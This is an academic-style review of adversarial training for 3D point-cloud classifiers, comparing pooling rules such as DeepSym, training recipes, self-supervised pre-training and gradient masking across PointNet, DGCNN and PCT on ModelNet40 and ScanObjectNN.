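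A large enough perturbation budget makes any label doubtful. Sun, Cao and colleagues placed ε = 0.05 at the edge of what people recognise, while Sun, Koenig and colleagues described clouds with the same distortion as still recognisable. Fu and colleagues tested 60 participants on Lego-like clouds. The participants recognised 93.8% of the intact objects, 91.8% with cubes of side 0.05, 84.3% at 0.1 and 66.8% at 0.2. Rebuilding a surface from cubes of side 0.05 displaces it by at most 0.05 in each coordinate, so the distortion is similar in size to the usual budget, and it barely reduced recognition. The comparison is loose, because the cubes distort a shape in a regular way that no attacker chose, and the ten classes included neither vases nor flower pots. Still, 0.05 seems well within what people can recognise when the objects are clearly distinct.

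Some experiments use much larger budgets. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) used 0.20 for adversarial training, the size at which Fu and colleagues' participants misjudged a third of the objects. At that budget, the regions around two clouds overlap unless some coordinate differs by more than 0.40, which puts far more pairs of shapes in conflict than a budget of 0.05 does. A large loss of clean accuracy in such an experiment may simply mean that the network had to learn labels that no longer fit the distorted shapes.

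## Experiments on pooling, network design and the training recipe

Published figures for the same network can differ widely. After plain adversarial training, PointNet's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 was 80.5% in a 2020 study and 87.7% in a 2021 study, although both trained with seven steps of PGD and tested with 200 steps at ε = 0.05. Experiments that keep the attack fixed and change one component at a time help explain such gaps.

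### An early test with a single-step attack

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, tried adversarial training on PointNet with a much simpler attack than PGD. It takes a single step along the gradient g of the loss and has a Euclidean budget for the whole cloud:

x_adv = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with ε = 1

Points with larger gradients move farther. If this budget were spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, each would change by about 0.018. Every update averaged the losses on the clean and attacked clouds, which corresponds to w = ½ in the weighted sum given earlier.

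The team used 16 of the 40 ModelNet40 classes, chosen by hand to avoid pairs that even people confuse, such as chair and stool. They attacked only clouds that the undefended network classified correctly, about 96% of the total, so that network's error rate without an attack is zero by construction.

| Attack on PointNet, 16 classes | Errors, undefended (%) | Errors after adversarial training (%) |
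|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| One step, budget for the whole cloud (used in training) | 39.8 | 7.3 |
| Ten steps, budget for the whole cloud | 74.2 | 37.1 |
| One step, every point moves 0.05 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Ten steps, separate limit for each point | 64.5 | 59.1 |
| Ten steps, points stay on the object's surface | 4.3 | 6.8 |

Adversarial training helped most against the attack used in training. Repeating that attack for ten steps still fooled the defended network on 37.1% of the objects, and the ten-step attack with a separate limit for each point was almost as effective as it was without the defense. Liu and colleagues concluded that the protection does not transfer well to perturbations with a different distribution.

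Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The drop may have been smaller, because the test left out objects that only the defended network could recognise. But the classes were easy to tell apart, the training attack was weak and half of the training loss came from clean clouds, so the drop could easily be larger with 40 classes and PGD training.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how many points max pooling hides from an attacker. The one-step attack moves each point by 0.05 if its gradient is non-zero and leaves the rest in place. The total displacement averaged 1.2, which corresponds to about 580 moved points (0.05 × √576 = 1.2), so the gradient was zero at more than 400 of the 1,024 points. Liu and colleagues considered this a natural strength of point-cloud networks, but the next study treated it as a weakness because the same gradients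 also have to train the network.

### Max, sum and median pooling

The most systematic comparison of pooling rules is by Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification*, another version of the paper that broke two earlier defences. They removed PointNet's T-Nets and dropout and trained it with PGD-7 only on perturbed clouds, otherwise following its default training program. They trained two related networks the same way, DeepSets and DSS, whose layers combine each point's features with a pooled summary of the whole cloud.

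PointNet reached 76.3% clean and 25.1% robust accuracy with sum pooling, 80.5% and 16.1% with max pooling, and 84.6% and 7.5% with median pooling. Clean accuracy rose as robust accuracy fell. The team attributes this to how well each pooling rule supports the two stages of adversarial training, although the pattern resembles the conflict between accuracy and robustness that theorists describe.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature column. If three points have the values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, it returns 0.9, and its gradient with respect to the three values is (1, 0, 0). In a cloud of 1,024 points, 1,023 entries in each column therefore contribute nothing to the weight update. Sun, Koenig and colleagues argue that adversarial training suffers from this loss of information and from the abrupt jumps when a different point becomes the maximum.

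Sum pooling has the gradient (1, 1, 1), so every point contributes to learning. However, it cannot give an informative point more weight than an uninformative one, which the team blames for sum pooling's low clean accuracy. Small shifts across the whole cloud can also add up.

Median pooling returns 0.4 and has the gradient (0, 1, 0). It slows down the inner attack, so it is less robust than the median's resistance to outliers might suggest. When an attacker pushes the middle value up, another point soon becomes the median and the output barely moves. PGD then needs many more steps to raise the loss, and seven are too few to find the worst perturbations. The network therefore trains on easy examples, which probably explains both its high clean accuracy and its collapse under a 200-step attack.

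Even a 200-step attack may overstate the robustness of median pooling. In another test, of PointNets trained with 20 steps, the median version's accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, while most of the others had levelled off by about 200. A weak attack can reverse the ranking of the pooling methods. Against a single-step attack, median pooling scored 77.6%, max pooling 72.8% and sum pooling 44.4%.

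Other work supports the idea that max pooling makes a network's decisions depend on few points. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) changed the pooling layer in PointNet and counted the points that contributed positively to a prediction. The average was 397 of 1,024 points with max pooling, 719 with average pooling and 868 with sum pooling.

Adversarial training can also change how evenly a network relies on its input points. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PointNet++ using Shapley values, which measure how much a point adds to the score of the correct class, averaged over many subsets of the other points. After ordinary training a few points had very high values, and after adversarial training none stood out. The adversarial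 training examples imitated corruptions such as noise and uneven density, so this is only indirect evidence about PGD.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) compared average and max pooling by the share of objects for which a program can prove that no attack within the budget succeeds. Single-step adversarial training raised this share most with average pooling, but part of the advantage may arise because the program can represent an average exactly.

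### Learned pooling and DeepSym

Sun, Koenig and colleagues tested two families of pooling rules that the network learns during training, one based on attention and the other on sorting.

Attention-based pooling gives each point a weight and adds up the weighted features:

g = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the list of features of point i, and a small network uses them to compute the point's weight aᵢ. The weights sum to 1. Each point has a single weight for all its features, so a wingtip that matters for one feature but not another gets the same weight in both. The team tested three versions, ATT, ATT-GATE and PMA, which behaved much like sum pooling.

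Sorting-based pooling can treat each feature differently. It sorts each feature's values from largest to smallest, so the original order of the points does not matter, and then applies learned weights to the ranks. In the three-point example, weights of (1, 0, 0) give the maximum, (1, 1, 1) the sum and (0, 1, 0) the median. Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would give 0.61. If an attacker raises the largest value from 0.9 to 1.2, this output rises by 0.15, half the increase in the maximum, and all three points receive a gradient.

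FSPool learns such weights separately for each feature. SoftPool sorts the whole cloud by each feature in turn, keeps the 32 top-ranked points each time and processes them with a convolutional layer. To keep this manageable, the team had to reduce the features per point from 1,024 to eight.

DeepSym, the team's own design, replaces the single set of weights with a deeper network. It has three steps:

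1. A learned matrix W transforms the features of every point: f′ᵢ = W fᵢ. The preceding layer sets all negative values to zero, which leaves about half the entries tied and makes sorting unstable. The transformation spreads them out again.
2. Each column j of the transformed table F′ is sorted in descending order: F̃′[:, j] = sort↓(F′[:, j]).
3. A small network reduces each sorted column to one number: gⱼ = MLP(F̃′[:, j]). Its layers shrink the 1,024 values to 512, 128, 32, 8 and finally 1.

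All columns share the network in the third step, so the pooling can be deep without separate weights for each feature. When the number of points in a cloud differs from the network's input length, DeepSym interpolates each sorted column to that length.

The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in that order, for all nine rules after training with PGD-7.

| Pooling | PointNet (%) | DeepSets (%) | DSS (%) |
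|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5 / 16.1 | 71.1 / 21.8 | 78.8 / 21.5 |
| Sum | 76.3 / 25.1 | 54.1 / 24.8 | 73.3 / 25.3 |
| Median | 84.6 / 7.5 | 72.7 / 11.0 | 82.4 / 9.3 |
| ATT | 73.5 / 22.1 | 52.3 / 23.2 | 72.8 / 23.9 |
| ATT-GATE | 75.1 / 23.2 | 63.9 / 24.8 | 73.3 / 26.1 |
| PMA | 73.9 / 25.4 | 51.9 / 20.9 | 72.5 / 23.9 |
| FSPool | 82.8 / 29.8 | 73.8 / 25.3 | 81.5 / 26.1 |
| SoftPool | 79.8 / 30.1 | 72.1 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 26.5 |
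| DeepSym | 82.7 / 33.6 | 74.2 / 26.9 | 81.6 / 31.4 |

In PointNet, DeepSym more than doubled the robust accuracy of max pooling and raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points. Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from sorting. FSPool, which also sorts but has only a single layer of weights, added 13.7 points, and DeepSym's extra depth added another 3.8. DeepSym's advantage over max pooling was smaller in DeepSets (5.1 points) and DSS (9.9 points).

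Increasing the training attack from seven steps to 20 widened the gap between DeepSym and max pooling. DeepSym's robust accuracy rose by 13.4 points to 47.0%, while max pooling's rose by 2.4 points to 18.5%. SoftPool reached 40.5%. The seven steps covered a total distance of 0.05, whereas the 20 steps of 0.005 covered 0.10, enough to go from one limit of the budget to the other. Max pooling's smaller gain from the stronger attack fits the claim that it limits what a network can learn from hard examples.

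DeepSym's extra layers could have protected the network only by making the attacker's gradients less useful. Black-box attacks can test this because they do not use gradients. With 2,000 queries per object, they left DeepSym's accuracy at 72% to 73%, well above the 52.5% and 55.4% that remained after two iterative white-box attacks. This suggests that the robustness does not come only from less useful gradients, although 2,000 queries are fairly few for a search over 3,072 coordinates.

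DeepSym also outperformed max pooling on ScanObjectNN, where the team trained with a single PGD step. Max pooling reached 75.2% clean and 16.8% robust accuracy, while DeepSym reached 76.7% and 22.8%.

However, classifying a cloud takes 3.10 milliseconds instead of 2.21, and memory use roughly doubles. The number of trainable parameters rises from 815,336 to 1,411,563, and the difference of 596,227 is exactly the number of parameters in the shared network. A separate 1,024 × 1,024 matrix for the first step would have added another million, so the measured version probably lacked one.

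### The training recipe

Sun, Cao and colleagues, whose 2021 paper is mainly about self-supervised pre-training, first looked for a better baseline. They kept max pooling in PointNet and changed three other things.

The team changed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. By default, PointNet lowers the rate exponentially, while DGCNN and PCT lower it along a cosine curve. The team instead held it constant between three cuts, dividing it by ten after 100, 150 and 200 of the 250 training rounds.

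PointNet's T-Nets make adversarial training unstable because a perturbation that distorts a T-Net's matrix distorts everything downstream. In repeated runs, removing the T-Nets raised average robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9% and clean accuracy from 87.2% to 87.6%.

In the third change, the team replaced PCT's usual farthest point sampling with DGCNN's neighbourhood layer, which centres a neighbourhood on every point. Farthest point sampling selects neighbourhood centres by repeatedly picking the point farthest from all those already chosen. Small shifts in the points can change which one is picked, so the network may group the cloud differently at every step of the inner attack.

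| Network | Recipe | Clean, normal training (%) | Clean, adversarial training (%) | Robust, adversarial training (%) | Clean-accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | default | 88.0 | 87.1 | 33.6 | 0.9 |
| PointNet | adjusted | 88.7 | 87.7 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| DGCNN | default | 91.3 | 90.6 | 58.7 | 0.7 |
| DGCNN | adjusted | 91.5 | 90.6 | 62.0 | 0.9 |
| PCT | default | 91.9 | 88.4 | 44.2 | 3.5 |
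| PCT | adjusted | 92.1 | 89.7 | 49.1 | 2.4 |

The adjustments raised robust accuracy by 3.3 to 4.9 points and never lowered clean accuracy. They clearly reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training only for PCT. The learning-rate schedule was the only change that applied to DGCNN, so DGCNN's results show the effect of the schedule alone. Its robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points, and its clean accuracy after adversarial training stayed the same.

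Differences of a few tenths of a point in the drop in clean accuracy mean little. When the team repeated adversarial training with five random seeds, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was about 0.4 points for PointNet and DGCNN and 0.5 for PCT. PointNet's robust accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, but DGCNN's lead of 24 points over PointNet is far too large to be due to chance.

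DGCNN's lead contradicts what Sun, Koenig and colleagues expected. They left DGCNN out of their study and expected adversarial training to fail in networks that search for nearest neighbours, because the choice of neighbours has no gradient. The missing gradient could also mislead the attacker and inflate the measured robustness, but DGCNN still came first when Sun, Cao and colleagues used Auto Attack, a stronger test than ordinary PGD. It led at other budgets too. At ε = 0.02 its robust accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 78.8% for PCT and 63.2% for PointNet. At ε = 0.06 it was 48.9%, compared with 37.2% for PCT and 25.1% for PointNet.

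The adjusted PCT starts with the same kind of neighbourhood layers as DGCNN and then adds attention. Its lower robustness is therefore more direct evidence against attention than a comparison of DGCNN with the original PCT would be, although the adjusted PCT and DGCNN still differ in other ways.

On ScanObjectNN's real scans, adversarial training lowered DGCNN's clean accuracy by 4.9 points, from 79.3% to 74.4%, a much larger drop than on ModelNet40. PCT lost 1.8 points and PointNet almost none. DGCNN was still the most accurate of the three, both with and without an attack.

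### Why PointNet lost more accuracy in 2020

Sun, Koenig and colleagues did not report a normally trained PointNet with exactly the same setup, so the loss of clean accuracy in their experiment can only be estimated. The ordinary PointNet that they attacked elsewhere in the paper had a clean accuracy of 88.3%, about eight points higher than the 80.5% after adversarial training. The 2021 study measured a loss of one point.

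After adversarial training, PointNet's clean accuracy was 7.2 points higher in the 2021 study than in the 2020 study, and its robust accuracy was 21.8 points higher. The adjusted training recipe explains little of this difference. The default recipe of 2021 already gave 87.1% clean and 33.6% robust accuracy, and the adjustments added only 0.6 and 4.3 points. That leaves 6.6 and 17.5 points unexplained. The T-Nets cannot be responsible, because the 2020 team had already removed them.

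Rotation is the most likely cause. PointNet's default training setup rotates each cloud by a random angle, and Sun, Koenig and colleagues kept this in their main 2020 experiments. The 2021 team generally followed DGCNN's setup, which shifts and jitters the clouds instead. When the 2020 team turned rotation off in a separate test with PGD-7, the baseline results improved, as the team had expected because the task was simpler. DeepSym still led by 13.6 points, so the benefit of better pooling does not seem to depend on rotation.

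Rotation does little harm in ordinary training. The original PointNet code rotates the training shapes and reached the published 89.2%. The large loss of accuracy seems to arise when the network has to handle rotation and attacks together. It must then classify correctly throughout a region around every rotated version of each shape, which may be too hard for a network as simple as PointNet or require more training shapes than ModelNet40 has.

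Other differences could contribute to the gap. The 2020 team removed dropout, which improved adversarial training on some image datasets, and their inner attack took steps of about 0.007 instead of 0.01. Training the 2021 version with and without rotation, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the gap rotation explains. A robot may see a chair from any side, so the eight-point loss could be the more realistic figure for robotics.

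The comparison also shows that choices papers often mention only in passing can matter as much as a new pooling layer such as DeepSym. With PGD-7, DeepSym reached 82.7% clean and 33.6% robust accuracy in the 2020 setup, while plain max pooling reached 87.7% and 37.9% in the 2021 setup.

### Tests on newer networks

Recent work on defences still relies heavily on the older networks. *APC* (2026), which proposes a way to counteract perturbations before classification, reports clean accuracy on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) includes PointMamba, a newer network that uses a state-space model instead of attention, but tests attacks only on a version with ordinary training.

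*Beyond Defenses* compares more networks, using adversarial training as a baseline for its own method. Besides the three older networks, it covers CurveNet, which gathers features along curves through the cloud, and PointMLP, a deep network built from simple layers. The training attack was 20-step PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.05, and half of the loss came from clean clouds. The table shows accuracy before and after adversarial training. The attack in the third column is 20-step PGD with an L∞ limit, whose size the paper does not state.

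| Network | ModelNet40, clean (%) | ModelNet40, L∞ attack (%) | ScanObjectNN, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.0 → 89.1 | 11.4 → 21.6 | 67.8 → 67.9 |
| PointNet++ | 91.3 → 92.0 | 11.6 → 19.5 | 79.5 → 79.1 |
| DGCNN | 91.4 → 91.6 | 7.5 → 42.6 | 76.8 → 75.8 |
| CurveNet | 90.3 → 90.6 | 63.9 → 75.6 | 76.3 → 77.1 |
| PointMLP | 89.7 → 91.5 | 10.8 → 32.8 | 78.9 → 83.7 |

Clean accuracy rose in seven of the ten cases, by as much as 4.8 points for PointMLP on ScanObjectNN. The training attack was probably very weak, so these gains do not show that newer networks can be adversarially trained without losing clean accuracy. If the Euclidean budget applies to the whole cloud, as it usually does, it allows an average change of only about 0.0006 in each of the 6,144 coordinates, nearly 80 times less than the usual L∞ budget. Perturbations that small may act mainly as extra training data.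 Results for the older networks also suggest a weak attack, since DGCNN lost only 1.0 point on ScanObjectNN here, compared with 4.9 in the 2021 study.

CurveNet was unusual in withstanding the L∞ attack fairly well even with ordinary training. But an attack that added 100 points to each cloud cut its ModelNet40 accuracy to 0.4%, and adversarial training on shifted points raised that to only 2.2%.

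## Experiments with self-supervised pre-training

Labelled 3D shapes are scarce, which may limit what adversarial training can achieve. Self-supervised learning lets a network learn more from the same shapes by training it on a task whose answers a program can generate without human labelling. In their main experiments, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested whether such tasks make PointNet, DGCNN and PCT more robust. They used the adjusted recipe from the previous section, training with PGD-7 and testing with 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.05. The tasks used the same datasets as the later classification, so the networks saw no additional shapes.

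### Three tasks without labels

In the rotation task, the network predicts which of 6 or 18 preset orientations each cloud has been rotated to.

The jigsaw task divides the cube around the cloud into 27 or 64 equal cells and shuffles them, along with the points inside. With 27 cells, each is about 0.67 wide, enough to hold an armrest or part of a leg. The network learns to predict which cell each point came from by combining the point's own features with a pooled description of the whole cloud.

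The reconstruction task trains the network as an autoencoder. The network compresses the cloud into 1,024 numbers, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the cloud from them. The decoder starts with a fixed set of points, arranged as a plane, a sphere or a random Gaussian cloud, and moves them in two stages to match the object. The loss is the Chamfer distance between the rebuilt cloud and the original.

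### Pre-training and joint training

Let θ be the weights of the main network, φ those of its classification layers and ψ those of the extra layers for the self-supervised task. This task has its own input x_t and answer y_t. For example, x_t can be a shuffled cloud and y_t the original cell of every point.

In adversarial pre-training, the team first trained θ and ψ on the task while attacking the input:

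min over θ, ψ of E[ max over σ in S of L_task(x_t + σ, y_t; θ, ψ) ]

For the adversarial autoencoder, the attack is chosen to change the 1,024 numbers as much as possible, and training keeps them stable while also reducing the reconstruction error on clean clouds. Ordinary pre-training leaves out the attack. After either kind of pre-training, the team replaced the pre-training task's layers with new classification layers and fine-tuned the network with plain adversarial training. Fine-tuning can change every weight in θ, so pre-training only provides a starting point. Pre-training and fine-tuning each took 250 rounds.

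Joint training minimises the classification loss under attack, L_class, and the task's own loss in a single stage:

min over θ, φ, ψ of E[ max over σ in S of L_class(x + σ, y; θ, φ) ] + λ · L_task(x_t, y_t; θ, ψ)

The team set λ = 1. The attack applies only to the classification loss, and the task's clouds stay unperturbed.

### Gains in clean and robust accuracy

The two tables give clean and robust accuracy, in that order, for some of the settings. The jigsaws have 27 cells, the rotation task has 18 orientations, and the autoencoder starts from a Gaussian cloud.

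| Training on ModelNet40 | PointNet (%) | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7 / 0.3 | 91.5 / 3.2 | 92.1 / 2.3 |
| Plain AT | 87.7 / 37.9 | 90.6 / 62.0 | 89.7 / 49.1 |
| Rotation, then AT | 87.2 / 48.3 | 91.1 / 64.1 | 90.2 / 49.5 |
| Autoencoder, then AT | 87.4 / 48.9 | 90.8 / 63.3 | 89.7 / 50.3 |
| Jigsaw, then AT | 87.6 / 50.1 | 90.0 / 67.4 | 90.4 / 51.1 |
| Adversarial jigsaw, then AT | 88.2 / 52.1 | 89.6 / 65.8 | 89.8 / 51.3 |
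| Jigsaw and AT jointly | 87.6 / 42.5 | 91.0 / 62.3 | 90.2 / 43.1 |

| Training on ScanObjectNN | PointNet (%) | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.8 / – | 79.3 / – | 74.2 / – |
| Plain AT | 69.9 / 23.7 | 74.4 / 30.9 | 72.4 / 20.5 |
| Rotation, then AT | 69.5 / 25.0 | 73.8 / 32.2 | 72.5 / 20.1 |
| Autoencoder, then AT | 69.7 / 23.8 | 75.6 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 24.8 |
| Jigsaw, then AT | 70.8 / 25.5 | 79.0 / 33.8 | 73.4 / 23.2 |
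| Adversarial jigsaw, then AT | 69.0 / 24.8 | 77.5 / 41.3 | 72.5 / 26.3 |
| Jigsaw and AT jointly | 69.4 / 25.5 | 77.1 / 38.9 | 72.1 / 20.7 |

On ModelNet40, PointNet gained the most. Adversarial jigsaw pre-training raised its robust accuracy by 14.2 points, or about 350 test objects, and halved the loss in clean accuracy from 1.0 to 0.5 points. Its robust accuracy also rose at perturbation budgets not used in training, from 63.2% to 76.0% at ε = 0.02 and from 25.1% to 43.2% at ε = 0.06.

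For DGCNN, the ordinary jigsaw raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6. The drop was probably due to chance. When Sun, Cao and colleagues repeated their best setting with five random seeds, DGCNN averaged 90.7% clean and 66.9% robust accuracy, compared with 90.5% and 61.7% for plain adversarial training.

ScanObjectNN leaves more room for improvement because plain adversarial training lowered DGCNN's clean accuracy there by 4.9 points. Pre-training with the ordinary jigsaw recovered almost all of this loss, bringing clean accuracy to 79.0%, but added only 2.9 points of robust accuracy. The adversarial jigsaw added 10.4 points of robust accuracy and recovered 3.1 points of clean accuracy. A designer who can train only one network therefore still has to give up either 1.5 points of clean accuracy or 7.5 points of robust accuracy.

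The evidence for that choice comes from single runs, however, and with 64 cells instead of 27 the two jigsaws had almost the same clean accuracy. The ordinary jigsaw gave 76.2% clean and 35.3% robust accuracy, and the adversarial one gave 76.1% and 40.6%. Over five seeds, DGCNN's best setting averaged 76.2% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of about one point, so the 79.0% may have been a lucky run. It is safer to estimate that pre-training recovers about two of the 4.9 points of lost clean accuracy than all of them.

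The size of the recovery also depends on the comparison. The 79.3% for normal training comes from a DGCNN without pre-training, and results for a different attack suggest that pre-training might have improved that network too. When the team adversarially trained DGCNN on clouds with 100 added points, clean accuracy was 77.4% without pre-training and 83.1% after jigsaw pre-training with 64 cells, well above normal training. A fair measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training would compare two pre-trained networks, one fine-tuned normally and one adversarially, but the study doesn't include this comparison. The pre-trained networks also had twice as many training rounds as the baseline. This alone might explain part of the gain, although the differences between pre-training tasks suggest that the content of pre-training matters too.

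After training against the dropping attack, DGCNN without pre-training classified 89.1% of the clean ModelNet40 clouds correctly but 93.6% of the attacked ones, more than the 91.5% that a normally trained network reaches on clean clouds. The team attributes this to the network having trained only on clouds with missing points. Another possible reason is that the attack uses the correct label to choose which points to delete, so the network could learn to infer the label from the gaps. Nobody tested this, but a score above normal clean accuracy is poor evidence of robustness.

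### Why joint training helped less

Joint training improved PointNet's robust accuracy on ModelNet40 by 4 to 9 points, less than pre-training did, and hardly changed DGCNN's. With the rotation and jigsaw tasks, it lowered PCT's robust accuracy from 49.1% to between 40.9% and 44.3%. On ScanObjectNN, it left PCT's almost unchanged and raised DGCNN's to 38.9%, more than pre-training with the ordinary jigsaw task did.

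Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a conflict between the two kinds of input. A rotated photograph keeps the same colours and much the same local patterns, so the extra task doesn't interfere much with classification. Rotating or shuffling a point cloud changes its coordinates greatly, and the network receives no other information. The team normalised the two kinds of input separately to reduce the conflict, but apparently this was not enough.

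The reconstruction task offers a partial test, because its input is the same unrotated, unshuffled cloud that the classifier sees. With this task, joint training left PCT's robust accuracy on ModelNet40 at 48.7% to 49.2%, so the harm disappeared along with the difference in input. The team also claims that attention makes PCT more vulnerable to the conflict because every point can influence every other. This is conjecture, because they did not vary the reach of attention while keeping the rest of PCT the same.

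### Do local features explain the gains?

The team attributes the success of both the jigsaw task and DGCNN to local features that keep a perturbation from spreading. Neighbouring points together describe how smooth the surface is, so a network that has learned stable local features can correct for a shifted point. The jigsaw task requires the network to recognise displaced pieces of a surface as well as the whole object, whereas rotation and reconstruction depend more on overall shape.

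Some results fit this account. The jigsaw was the best task for DGCNN on both datasets. The team also tried contrastive pre-training, which teaches a network to give similar features to two versions of the same cloud. The team considers this another global task. It raised DGCNN's robust accuracy on ModelNet40 by only 0.7 points, though the network's clean accuracy of 91.6% matched that of normal training. *PointACL* (2022) later combined contrastive pre-training with adversarial attacks.

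The most obvious problem for the explanation is that PointNet gained more from the jigsaw on ModelNet40 than either of the other networks, even though it cannot compute features from neighbouring points. It gained 14.2 points from the jigsaw and 10.4 from rotation alone. The jigsaw was also not always the best task, since PCT reached its highest robust accuracy on ScanObjectNN, 28.7%, with adversarial rotation.

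A more serious problem is that the measurements may overstate DGCNN's robustness. DGCNN's choice of neighbours has no gradient, so PGD can calculate how shifting points changes the features within the current neighbourhoods, but not how it would change the neighbourhoods. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) gave disrupted gradients as one reason for DGCNN's apparent robustness. *Beyond Defenses* describes the changing neighbourhoods as a weakness, because even small shifts can alter which points DGCNN connects.

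*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) examined the problem using two attacks, SPSA and Nattack, that don't need the network's gradients. These attacks try many perturbations and use the network's outputs to find a harmful direction. The paper says the networks had standard adversarial training, but their PGD scores are identical to the best scores for pre-trained networks in the 2021 study, so they are probably the same networks.

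| Attack on ModelNet40, ε = 0.05 | PointNet (%) | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.1 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| Auto Attack | 40.5 | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| SPSA, no gradients | 56.7 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Nattack, no gradients | 55.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't. This holds for PointNet, but DGCNN and PCT lose most of their remaining accuracy only when the attacker ignores the gradients. Sun, Nie and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour layers, which the adjusted PCT also contains, hide the gradients from PGD. DGCNN's first place in the 2021 Auto Attack test did not rule this out, because the version used also follows gradients. The 2021 transfer attacks between copies of the same design did not rule it out either, because all the copies had the same hidden gradients. The published version of the work, *A Critical Revisit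 of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), still describes hidden gradients as a major limitation of adversarial training on point clouds.

This reverses the ranking of the three networks and removes the main evidence for the local-feature explanation. DGCNN's lead may mostly reflect how poorly PGD attacks it. The same weakness affects training, because when the inner attack fails, the network learns from point clouds that are too easy. PointNet's gain from pre-training is more credible, since neither gradient-free attack did better than PGD. Even so, Auto Attack's 40.5% is a more cautious figure for PointNet's robustness than 52.1%. For DGCNN and PCT, only the changes in clean accuracy can be accepted as reported.

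### Combining networks from different tasks

Attacks computed on a network pre-trained with one task often failed against a network pre-trained with another. On ModelNet40, robust accuracy was at least about 10 points higher under such transfer attacks than under direct ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore combined three networks of the same design, one pre-trained with each task. For each class, they took either the highest or the average of the three scores. They then attacked the combination directly with 200 steps of PGD.

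The best combinations reached a robust accuracy of 53.5% for PointNet, 69.4% for DGCNN and 57.9% for PCT on ModelNet40. PCT gained the most, 6.6 points over its best single network, while the other two gained at most 2 points. On ScanObjectNN, a combination of three DGCNNs had 79.1% clean and 42.6% robust accuracy, both higher than for either jigsaw version. Classifying each object takes three times the computation. The study did not test a combination of three networks pre-trained on the same task with different random seeds, so it's unclear how much the variety of tasks contributed. The figures for DGCNN and PCT also come from PGD, so they don't reflect weaknesses that PGD misses.

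### Labelling the parts of an object

The team also studied part segmentation, in which the network labels every point with the part it belongs to, such as the seat, back or leg of a chair. To score the labels, they counted the points that both the network and the correct labelling assigned to each part, divided that count by the number of points that at least one of them assigned to it, and averaged the results.

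| Training on ShapeNetPart | PointNet, clean / attacked | DGCNN, clean / attacked | PCT, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.2 / 32.5 | 84.2 / 42.0 | 84.2 / 34.6 |
| Plain AT | 79.2 / 62.7 | 82.9 / 69.5 | 82.6 / 67.8 |
| Jigsaw with 64 cells, then AT | 79.4 / 63.1 | 82.9 / 70.3 | 82.4 / 68.4 |

PointNet lost 4.0 points of clean overlap, about three times as much as DGCNN, although the two models had lost nearly the same amount of clean accuracy in ModelNet40 classification. Pre-training recovered very little, and even the best setting, an adversarial jigsaw, brought PointNet back to only 79.9.

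Normally trained networks withstand the attack far better here than in classification, where their accuracy falls almost to zero. The team suggests that they memorise where parts usually are. All the shapes face the same way, so points in the lower half of a chair mostly belong to its legs, and a shift of 0.05 rarely moves a point out of its usual region. Rotating the shapes at random would test this, but the team did not try it. The networks also receive the object's class as an input, so the attack cannot make them mistake a chair for a table. That alone could explain much of the robustness.

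### Starting from larger pre-trained models

The pre-training in the 2021 study used fewer than 10,000 ModelNet40 shapes. Newer 3D models learn from far larger collections and match point clouds with images and text. They can therefore classify an object by comparing its features with descriptions of the classes, without training on ModelNet40. Larger training sets alone have not made these models robust. In *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising*, Luo, Qu and Gao (2024) attacked two of them with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 0.05. Accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 86.3% to 0.0% for Uni3D and from 75.6% to 2.1% for ULIP-2.

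The team's own, smaller model was pre-trained to remove random noise from point clouds and had no adversarial training. At its better settings, its accuracy was about 69% on clean clouds and about 20% under the same PGD attack. Another iterative gradient attack with the same budget reduced accuracy to 8% to 10%, so the PGD result probably overstates the model's robustness.

The closest thing to adversarial fine-tuning of a large model is the adversarial training baseline in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method keeps a pre-trained 3D model fixed and learns a few extra input vectors, called prompts, with guidance from an image model, a text model and a second 3D model. On ModelNet40, this method reached 90.5% clean accuracy and averaged 72.6% over eight white-box attacks, compared with 90.0% and 65.9% for adversarial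 training. On ScanObjectNN, it averaged 67.4% under attack, compared with 64.2% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 78.8% compared with 83.5%.

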